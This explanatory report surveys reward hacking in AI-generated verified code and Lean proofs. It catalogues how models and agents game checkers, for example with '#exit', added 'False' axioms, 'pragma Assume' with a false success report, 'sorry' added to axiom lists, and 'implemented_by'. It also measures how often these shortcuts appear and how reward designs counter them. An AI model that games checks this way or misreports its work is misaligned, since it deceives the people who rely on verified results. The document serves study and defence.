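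Tan then read the model's outputs for five of the test tasks. One task, Cowbell Packing, had a weak specification. Its only postcondition was `result >= 0`, and the model's entire solution was `result := 0;`. Another task, about the area of a farm, had a leaky specification. Its postcondition required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, a function already in the file that the program could call, so the model called it and returned the answer. Neither task was in the training set, so the model had not memorised these answers.

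The small reward for compiling also had a side effect. If only one program in a group of eight compiles, it gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a verified program would get among seven that score zero. Tan found that the model also drifted towards templates that compiled without verifying. Over the run, the verified outputs he logged were often short, and the model's answers to each of the five tasks became nearly identical from one checkpoint to the next.

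Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the 58.1% came from bad specifications. Tan defines a "hack rate" as the share of verified programs that altered the specification or used a forbidden construct. Neither example would count, because both programs were verified against the original specification without forbidden constructs.

### Training on cleaner tasks

To remedy this, Tan changed the tasks. He had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark on difficulty, how faithfully the specification matched the description, and how much of the answer the specification leaked. He kept 1,149 tasks, using 919 for training and 230 for testing. Only 196 of the 677 tasks from APPS, the collection he used in his first run, remained. The filter removed easy tasks as well as faulty ones, and it allowed some leakage.

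On the new tasks, the mean test reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell back to 0.097 by the end of the run. Tan explains why cleaner tasks make learning harder. A group teaches the model something only if its attempts get different rewards. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and rewards are either 1 or 0, the chance of a mixed group of K attempts is:

```
1 - p^K - (1 - p)^K
```

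In groups of eight attempts, a real solution the model finds once in a thousand attempts shows up in 0.8% of groups, while a shortcut it finds once in twenty shows up in 34%. The model therefore gets far more practice at the shortcut, even if it is equally capable of learning either. Filtering out the tasks that permit shortcuts leaves many groups in which every attempt fails.

Tan next let a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, revise its work. The model could make up to four attempts at a task and saw Dafny's error messages after each failure. Success on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, and each further attempt reduced the reward by a quarter. Altering the specification or bypassing verification scored −0.5 instead of the earlier 0.

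According to the abstract, this multi-turn training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The thesis's own results table gives a different starting point:

| Run on the filtered tasks | Measure | Before training | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn, 7B model | Mean reward for one attempt | 0.3% | 24.7% | 9.7% |
| Multi-turn, 30B model | Verified within four attempts | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

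The 9.7% is the single-turn run's final mean reward, not a pass rate, so the abstract compares two models on two different measures. A mean reward of 0.097 could come from programs that nearly all compile but never verify. The multi-turn run's improvement, from 5.4% to 31.1%, is larger than the one in the abstract. In the body of the thesis, Tan warns that the two runs differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the error messages.

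The larger model learned in large part to produce correctly formatted files that compiled. The share of replies in the wrong format fell from about 70% to 1 or 2%, and the share that compiled rose from about 5% to 67%. The share of individual attempts that verified rose only from 1 or 2% to about 10%.

The model hardly learned to repair a failed proof. In Tan's test logs, 87 of 90 successful runs succeeded on the first attempt. In the training logs, when the first attempt failed, the model went on to submit an empty or nearly empty replacement 52.5% of the time. The reward did little to discourage this, because an empty body that compiles gets the same 0.1 as a serious attempt missing one invariant.

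### An unfinished proof without a warning

Unlike Cowbell Packing, which had a faulty task and a sound check, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) had a faulty check. Ren, Shao and colleagues trained a Lean prover with GRPO, using 256 problems per iteration and 32 attempts at each. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 if not. If only one of the 32 attempts at a problem is accepted, that attempt has an advantage of +5.57.

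They chose training problems that the model could already solve, but not easily. This produces many mixed groups, but a problem that the model can "solve" only through a shortcut would also qualify. In an earlier training stage, they repeatedly fine-tuned a model on its own accepted proofs, so any accepted shortcut would have become a training example. The study of Rust training data, which used a similar loop, predicted that cheating would grow without a filter.

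The shortcut involved `apply?`, a Lean tactic that searches the library for a lemma that might prove the current goal. People use it while writing a proof, then replace it with the lemma it suggests. If the search doesn't finish the proof, Lean should warn that the proof is incomplete. A defect in Lean let `apply?` suppress that warning, so an unfinished proof could look complete.

Some of the published proofs for PutnamBench, a set of problems from a university mathematics competition, relied on the defect. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* claims in its abstract to solve 49 of 658 problems, but the corrected count is 47. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later lists DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score as 7.1%, which matches the corrected count.

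Losing two problems hardly changes the benchmark result, but the defect may have mattered more during training. If the check used in training had it too, every proof that exploited it earned the full reward. The published proofs don't establish that training taught the model to do this. The model was allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem on PutnamBench, so if it occasionally writes `apply?`, as people do, it could have triggered the defect by chance.

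### The surge at step 80

Wang and colleagues caught a model learning to defeat a check during training. They were training a 560-billion-parameter Lean prover at Meituan, and around step 80 the pass rate on the training problems jumped. Their check required that the file compile and that the target theorem be unchanged, but the model could edit everything around the theorem.

An appendix to *LongCat-Flash-Prover* sorts the resulting shortcuts into nine classes:

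| Class | What the submission does |
|---|---|
| Changed theorem | Proves a trivial statement under the original name |
| Early exit | Puts the command `#exit` above the theorem, so Lean never reads it |
| Unproved assumption | Declares an axiom such as `False` |
| New syntax | Adds macros or notation that change how Lean processes the file |
| Disabled safety check | Marks a circular argument as `unsafe` or `partial` |
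| Extra variable | Declares a contradictory premise that the original problem lacks |
| Redefined concept | Gives a name used in the statement, such as `pow`, a new meaning |
| Local instance | Makes "divides" true of any two numbers |
| Altered prerequisite | Changes a definition supplied with the problem |

The appendix illustrates the classes with one competition problem about the divisors of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ. If the problem file defined 2025 under the name `year`, a submission could redefine `year` as 15. The difference would then always be zero, which every number divides, so the theorem would become easy to prove.

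An early exit can pass two checks that each work as designed. Lean reports no error because it stops at `#exit`, before it reaches the theorem. A comparison of the source text still finds the theorem exactly as the user wrote it.

Wang and colleagues then added what they call *legality detection*. A small parser turns the original problem and the submission into syntax trees, and a script compares them and rejects any difference of the listed kinds. They resumed training from step 80 with this check in the reward. Afterwards, they had both versions of the model attempt the same 1,024 training problems:

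| Proofs that pass | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 1,003 | 715 |
| Also leaves the target theorem unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| Also passes legality detection | 286 | 499 |

The first model outscores the second by the old standard, 97.6% to 68.6%, but trails it by the new one, 27.9% to 48.7%. A developer who chose between them by the old score would have kept the wrong model. The first model might have been able to prove more than 286 of the problems, but training gave it no more reward for a real proof than for a shortcut.

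Only four of the first model's 1,003 compiling proofs failed the comparison of target theorems. The reward had included that check, so training had discouraged changes to the theorem itself but not to the surrounding file. Of the remaining 999 proofs, 713 failed legality detection.

The repaired reward didn't eliminate the problem. Of the second model's 702 proofs that passed the old checks, 203 (29%) failed the new one. The model may have kept behaviors it learned before step 80, or the parser may reject some legitimate proofs. Wang and colleagues report neither a false-alarm rate nor the number of cases in each class.

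In a separate proof search after training, the prompt forbids the model from inventing false lemmas to reach a contradiction and tells it to answer "UNPROVABLE" instead if it finds that the theorem is wrong.

### Ranking shortcuts below honest failures

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* describes a training environment designed from the start to anticipate shortcuts. The model has up to 20 turns to work on a program. It can run the verifier, execute the code, request an audit of its work, and submit more than once. The best submission counts.

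The reward starts from the share of proof obligations that the submission meets. The environment sorts obligations into five categories, such as postconditions and loop invariants, and calculates for each category c:

```
r_c = max(0, N_c - e_c) / N_c
```

For each category c of obligation, N_c is the number that the task requires, and e_c is the number of failures that the verifier reports. The *obligation ratio* is a weighted average of the share of obligations in each category that don't fail. When the model writes both code and proof, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety checks 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. The environment fixes N_c before the model starts, so the model can't improve its ratio by adding easy obligations such as `invariant true`.

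A fully verified submission gets a bonus of 2. An audit subtracts 1 if the specification has changed, and subtracts 3 if the submission uses an unchecked assumption or a similar escape hatch. Suppose that the two postconditions of `Sort` are the only obligations that count:

| What the model does | Score |
|---|---|
| Proves both postconditions | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Proves order but not rearrangement | 0.5 |
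| Deletes the rearrangement clause and verifies the rest | At most 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Never submits anything | −1.5 |
| Adds `assume Sorted(b)` | At most 1 − 3 = −2 |

An honest failure therefore scores at least as well as a changed specification, and giving up scores better than assuming the result. The penalty for never submitting is there because a model that usually scores near zero might otherwise learn to stop trying.

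Partial credit also gives the model something to learn from when every attempt in a group fails. But it can reward useless programs, as Tan's 0.1 for compiling did. A `Sort` that returns an empty sequence gets 0.5 because its output is provably ordered, the same score as a nearly finished insertion sort. The bonus favours complete proofs only in groups where at least one attempt produces one.

When the model writes only the proof for existing code, the environment also uses *hidden probes*. It inserts each annotation from a reference proof into the submission as an assertion, to test whether the model's annotations are strong enough to prove it. The probes are not added as loop invariants because the verifier would then assume them while proving the rest, which would strengthen the submission being tested.

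The following results are for a model with 35 billion parameters. SWE-Proof is a set of tasks based on real issues in Python projects. The binary reward is 1 for a sound proof and 0 otherwise.

| Share of test tasks verified | Before training | Binary reward | Obligation-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, code and proof | 66.1% | 71.0% | 93.5% |
| DafnyBench, proof only | 67.4% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
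| SWE-Proof, code and proof | 56.3% | – | 100% |
| SWE-Proof, proof only | 3.1% | – | 68.8% |

These figures come from the checkpoint that did best on the test tasks, so they are somewhat optimistic. In the runs where the model wrote both code and proof, a second model, trained only on proofs and then frozen, could also rewrite the annotations. This second model accounts for 4.8 points of the 93.5% on DafnyBench. Although the training did not include Verus, it also raised the model's score on Verus tasks that required both code and proof from 17.2% to 36.6%.

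The comparison with the binary reward shows the value of partial credit but not of the audit, because both runs gave credit only for sound proofs. The main experiments include no run without the audit and no count of the shortcuts it rejected, so they don't show how often the model tried one.

The audit also can't fix a weak specification. Many of DafnyBench's specifications failed Zeng and colleagues' equivalence check. When the model writes both the code and the proof, some programs among the 93.5% may therefore meet their specifications without doing what the original authors intended.

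One experiment, on SWE-Proof, includes a test outside the verifier. The model also had to repair the real project, and the environment ran tests that the model never saw. The proof covers a separate Python model of the required behaviour, so it doesn't guarantee that the repair is correct. With the frozen prover available, the share of issues resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, and the share of programs verified rose from 76.1% to 88.1%. Without the frozen prover, the rise in resolved issues was too irregular to distinguish from chance.

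### Bad tasks, faulty checks and intent

These cases fall into two types, depending on whether a flawless checker would have accepted the submission. It would have accepted `result := 0;` because the program meets the contract for Cowbell Packing, so the model was exploiting a bad task. It would have rejected a file that hides the theorem behind `#exit` or leaves a proof unfinished. In those cases, the model defeated a check.

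The two problems need different remedies, because a stricter check would not have helped Tan and better tasks would not have helped Wang and colleagues. The penalty of −0.5 is also suitable only when a model defeats a check. Penalising the program that returns 0 would require a way to recognise it, and anyone who could recognise it could repair the specification instead.

GRPO makes the tokens of accepted attempts more likely, whatever led the model to write them. It would produce the same results with a model that had no idea what a shortcut was. The surge at step 80 therefore shows that training selected for shortcuts, but not that the model recognised them as such. The word "hacking" is misleading in both cases if it is taken to mean that the model decided to cheat.

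Tan's case is slightly more suggestive, because the prompt included the English description, which clearly required something other than zero. But the 7-billion-parameter model may have been unable to solve the problem, and the reward never depended on the description. A more informative experiment would give the same model each task twice, once with the weak contract and once with a complete one. If the model solved the complete version but returned 0 for the weak one, inability would no longer explain the shortcut. Even then, the model might have treated the contract as the whole task.

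## How often shortcuts appear in released proofs and agent runs

Shortcuts can be counted without determining what the model intended, but the rate depends on what they are counted against. A 5% shortcut rate could mean 5% of everything the model wrote, 5% of what the checker accepted, or 5% of the tasks that a benchmark lists as solved. These three rates can differ greatly for the same model.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

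Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 5% of its attempts, and the checker misses every one. The share of accepted outputs that are shortcuts then depends on how often the model finds a real proof:

| Real proofs per 1,000 attempts | Shortcuts per 1,000 attempts | Shortcuts among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | 50 | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 10 | 50 | 83% |
| 0 | 50 | 100% |

The model takes shortcuts equally often in every row. Only the difficulty of the tasks changes.

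Benchmarks usually count a task as solved if any one of several attempts passes, which widens the gap. With 32 independent attempts per task and the rates in the third row:

```
some attempt is accepted        1 - 0.94^32 = 86%
some attempt is a real proof    1 - 0.99^32 = 28%
```

The published score would be 86%, although the model had found real proofs for only 28% of the tasks.

Filtering also changes the measured rate of shortcuts. If a filter catches every shortcut, the accepted outputs contain none, but the model still took one in 5% of its attempts. *FormalQualBench*, a set of Lean theorems at the level of PhD qualifying exams, calls for checking every proof with Comparator and permits only the three standard axioms. The resulting scores exclude proofs with added axioms, so they don't measure how often agents tried to add one. The success rates in the vericoding benchmark have the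 same limitation.

How often a model takes shortcuts also depends on its incentives. An agent scored only on whether an error message disappears has more incentive to take one than an agent that is allowed to report failure.

### A clean audit of miniF2F

*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) audited proofs that developers had published for the competition problems in miniF2F. It listed the axioms behind 635 proofs, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B. None used `sorry`, and none depended on any axiom beyond the standard ones and those that express trust in Lean's compiler. Eleven of the Kimina proofs used `native_decide`, so all the Kimina proofs pass if one trusts the compiler, and 94% pass if one doesn't.

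The files released as miniF2F proofs for Goedel-Prover-V2, another open Lean prover, contain the problem statements with `sorry` where the proofs should be. A scan for `sorry` would flag every file, but the result would not be a shortcut rate, because the release contains no proofs to audit.

Yang and colleagues also used a program that scores how similar two texts are to estimate that 15.2% of the formal statements in DeepSeek's test-set files don't match the English problems. Those statements come from the miniF2F benchmark, so the figure measures faults in the benchmark rather than anything DeepSeek's model did.

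The axiom audit covered only miniF2F, so its clean result is consistent with the faulty DeepSeek proofs on PutnamBench, which relied on the `apply?` defect. PutnamBench is also much harder. DeepSeek published 438 proofs for miniF2F's 488 problems, while the corrected PutnamBench count is 47 out of 658. With so few valid proofs, even a few false ones make up a noticeable share of the total.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three DeepSeek proofs that relied on the defect, two on PutnamBench and one on miniF2F. If the miniF2F proof was among the 438, one of the two audits is wrong about it, but it may have come from a different set of files, since DeepSeek's prover comes in more than one size.

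### DeepSeek's prover on PutnamBench

Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, provide the most informative count because they audited every proof that compiled, not just those selected for publication. They tested small versions (7 or 8 billion parameters) of the DeepSeek, Goedel and Kimina provers on four benchmarks. Each model either wrote its proofs independently or used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which breaks a problem into steps and spends more attempts on the branches that have scored well.

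An attempt initially counted as a success if it compiled and a scan found no `sorry`. Bodla and Yang then added `#print axioms` to every successful proof and compiled it again. For DeepSeek's model on the 659 problems of PutnamBench, the counts changed as follows:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Depended on `sorryAx` | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent proofs | 32 | 13 | 4 (31%) | 9 |
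| Independent proofs | 128 | 18 | 8 (44%) | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 (41%) | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 (43%) | 25 |

With independent proofs, quadrupling the number of attempts produced one more real solution and four more false ones. These are small numbers from single runs, but they fit the hypothetical calculation, in which extra attempts add false successes faster than real ones when real ones are rare.

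The audit also reverses the ranking of DeepSeek's and Goedel's models. With tree search and 128 attempts, DeepSeek's model was initially credited with solving 44 problems and Goedel's with 36, but the audit reduced DeepSeek's count to 25 and left Goedel's unchanged. None of the successful proofs from Goedel's or Kimina's model depended on `sorryAx`. Goedel's developers also used reinforcement learning with feedback from Lean, so this kind of training doesn't always produce the shortcut.

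At 128 attempts, the share of false solutions is almost the same with tree search as without it, and Bodla and Yang don't attribute the false proofs to the search. Tree search could in principle make the problem worse, because a false proof that compiles raises the score of its branch, which then receives more attempts.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain where the shortcut appeared. DeepSeek's model failed on about a quarter of the miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts at each, but none of those failures became a false success. On a set of 200 physics problems, it produced the suspicious pattern for only one, and that attempt didn't compile. The known exploit combines `apply?` with particular lemmas about the sizes of sets, and Bodla and Yang suggest that the model had too little knowledge of formalised physics to build the code around it. That is a guess, but the results show that one model's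 shortcut rate per attempt can differ greatly between benchmarks.

The rate is also specific to one version of the checker. Bodla and Yang used Lean 4.15.0, and according to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the defect affected versions before 4.20.0. With a repaired version, the same false proofs would presumably have counted as ordinary failures.

### Frontier agents on Lean projects

Most people who generate verified code use general-purpose agents rather than specialised provers. Ye and colleagues tested such agents on their 43 Lean projects, which contain 2,705 specifications, and allowed 90 minutes for each project. The strongest agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications when it also wrote the code and 85.8% when it wrote only the proofs. For 14% of the specifications it failed to prove, the grader had rejected its attempt as cheating.

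The agent failed on only about one in seven or eight specifications, so the 14% of failures that ended in a rejected shortcut amount to roughly 2% of all specifications.

The "cheating" label also covers true claims proved with forbidden constructs, so the rate of forbidden constructs does not measure how often claims are false. In a project on Base58, a way of writing data with 58 letters and digits, GPT-5.5 proved that converting a symbol and back gives the original by having `native_decide` try all 58 cases. The claim is true and the tactic is legitimate Lean, but the proof relies on the compiler, which the benchmark forbids. In that project, 28 of the 53 specifications failed for this reason.

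Claude Opus 4.8 had fewer rejections, but it also attempted fewer specifications. When it had to write both code and proofs, it left 1,095 specifications unproved. The grader rejected its proofs for 21 of these because they used forbidden axioms, and the model did not attempt the other 1,074. When it wrote only proofs, it attempted none of the 735 specifications it left unproved. An agent that runs out of time before it reaches the hard specifications has little chance to take shortcuts on them, so the low rejection count is weak evidence that the model avoids shortcuts.

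An axiom check would have missed another shortcut, which Ye and colleagues found while developing the benchmark. The agent had to write a function that finds the cost of the shortest path through a network. It defined the function as whatever value the specification called for. Lean can't run that definition, so the agent used `implemented_by` to make the compiled program run a real shortest-path algorithm. The optimality proofs became trivial, and none of them concerned the code that would run. That code was apparently correct, since it gave the same answers as the reference program on 20,440 generated networks, so testing would not have exposed the shortcut either. The grader now rejects a whole run if `implemented_by` appears in the implementation files. Under the earlier rules, the run would have counted as a success, lowering the measured shortcut rate.

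### Incidents without a rate

Some of the clearest cases come from reports that give no rate. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes using agents to write security software in SPARK, first with GPT-5.5 and later with Claude Opus 4.8. One component was ML-KEM, a scheme for agreeing on encryption keys that is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. In the first version of this component, the agent could not prove some of the proof obligations, so it bypassed them with `pragma Assume` and reported success.

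A human reviewer caught this, and the agent's instructions now forbid it. The agent then took a similar shortcut by marking many parts of the code `SPARK_Mode => Off`, which excludes them from proof. Philipp enforces the rule through the instructions and human review. An automatic ban would not work because some code, such as the network socket code, needs the setting.

The study doesn't report how many attempts or assumptions there were, so it can't be used to calculate a rate. It reports that GNATprove proved 49,280 obligations in the finished collection, but that number would be a poor denominator because GNATprove doesn't analyse the bodies of excluded code. An agent can therefore raise the share of obligations proved by excluding code it can't prove.

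The same project contained errors that were not shortcuts. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for session keys. Philipp reports that GNATprove discharged every proof obligation because no specification covered the order of the fields, and that only a test against another SSH program exposed the error. This case belongs in a survey of faulty verified code rather than one of escape hatches.

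An agent can also change the check itself. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which agents helped formalise a result from quantum complexity theory in Lean. On 20 May 2026, an automatic check was failing because one theorem depended on a lemma with a `sorry`. An agent made the check pass by adding `sorry` to its lists of expected axioms. An audit detected the edit fourteen minutes later. The next repair restored the lists and proved the lemma.

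According to the paper, this was the only recorded time in the project that an agent loosened those lists. That is reassuring about one kind of edit, but we can't calculate a rate without the number of sessions in which an agent faced a failing check.

### How the set-up changes the rate

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, measured shortcuts by the same models under different arrangements. They gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and asked for Lean axioms, a theorem and a proof. The problems test logical reasoning, not code, but they allow the same kind of shortcut because a model can add an axiom that the problem doesn't contain.

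Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming when a model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof in one pass. In some runs they told the models which answer to prove, whether or not it was right, and the models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof. They then split the work into two stages. The model first wrote the axioms and theorem, then wrote the proof and was not allowed to change them. In this setup, GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, or 12%, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in one run.

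In 59 of the 105 additions that the researchers classified, GPT-5 added the conclusion itself as an axiom. On the many problems where it added an axiom in some runs but not in others, the runs with an addition took an average of 2.06 rounds of proof writing, compared with 1.31 for the rest. This suggests that GPT-5 tended to add axioms after an attempt without them had failed.

Models did not always claim success after adding an axiom. In one case, GPT-5 added the conclusion as an axiom and obtained a proof that compiled, but then answered "Uncertain" because the axiom was illegitimate. DeepSeek-R1's single case does not mean that it was more faithful, because its errors tended to occur in the first stage, where it mistranslated premises, and comparing the two stages can't detect mistranslation.

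The set-up can also produce empty verification without any shortcut by the model. *Verified but Vacuous* describes a reproduction of an earlier Dafny pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. On two harder sets of problems, the figure was about 90%. The model was following the worked example in its prompt, which had no postcondition either. The example was a bare method followed by tests written as `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification. The researchers blame the metric, not the pipeline, because an acceptance rate doesn't show whether there was a postcondition to prove.

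The same researchers tested their own pipeline, which applies their filter for `ensures` clauses to every verified component, on two sets of Rust tasks. Even with the filter, 11% of the verified programs in one set and 15% in the other failed hidden tests. A failed test doesn't always indicate a weak specification, because a program with a genuine proof of correctness can still be too slow. *AxDafny* (2026) reports that 43 of 75 verified programs for easy competition problems failed tests. Of these, 39 ran out of time, 4 ran out of memory, and none gave a wrong answer.

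### Which figures can be compared

| Source | Finding | Out of | Incentive | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | None with `sorry`, 11 with `native_decide` | 635 published miniF2F proofs | Developers published the proofs to support a score | Axiom listing |
| Bodla and Yang | Between 4 of 13 and 19 of 44 false | PutnamBench problems that DeepSeek's model appeared to solve | Any proof that compiled without a visible `sorry` counted | Axiom listing |
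| Ye and colleagues | 14% rejected as cheating | Specifications that GPT-5.5 left unproved | Only complete projects counted as solved | Axiom list and screening of added declarations |
| Kim and colleagues | 107 with added axioms | 909 two-stage runs of GPT-5 | A proof was needed for a definite answer, but "Uncertain" was allowed | Comparison with the locked axioms |
| *Verified but Vacuous* | 94.7% without a postcondition | 1,625 accepted HumanEval programs | The example in the prompt had none | Search for `ensures` |
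| Philipp | `pragma Assume`, then excluded code | No count of attempts | The agent had to clear failed obligations | Human review |
| *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* | One loosened axiom list | No count of sessions | An automatic check had to pass | Audit of the changes |

Comparisons are sound when the same people applied the same check to the same tasks. On that basis, DeepSeek's model took this shortcut more often than Goedel's on PutnamBench, and GPT-5 added axioms more often than DeepSeek-R1 when both were required to use only locked axioms.

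Rows of the table are rarely comparable. GPT-5's 12% is a share of runs on logic puzzles, while GPT-5.5's roughly 2% is a share of specifications in software projects, and the two checks look for different things. The drop is therefore not evidence that newer models take fewer shortcuts. Xena's finding that 38 of 290 formalised results lack the paper's main theorem doesn't belong in the table, because it measures incomplete formalisation.

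*An Auditable Harness for AI-Assisted Lean Formalization* reports a pilot in which two models related to GPT-5 made 24 attempts to prove lemmas about data privacy and never changed the assigned statement. This is a small sample. Even if the true rate of changed statements were 12%, 24 independent attempts would contain none about one time in twenty.

Setting tasks that have no honest solution removes the effect of difficulty, because every accepted output must be a shortcut. Che and colleagues' test came close to this, since most of its locked theorems were false. Kim and colleagues asked models to prove each conclusion and, separately, its negation, which can't both follow from consistent premises. The models proved both for 7 to 11 of the 203 problems taken from FOLIO, a larger collection, depending on the model and the prompt. Most of these cases came from faults in FOLIO, usually contradictory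 premises, and only zero to four remained after the researchers removed the faulty problems. Such tests can therefore overcount shortcuts unless someone checks the tasks first.
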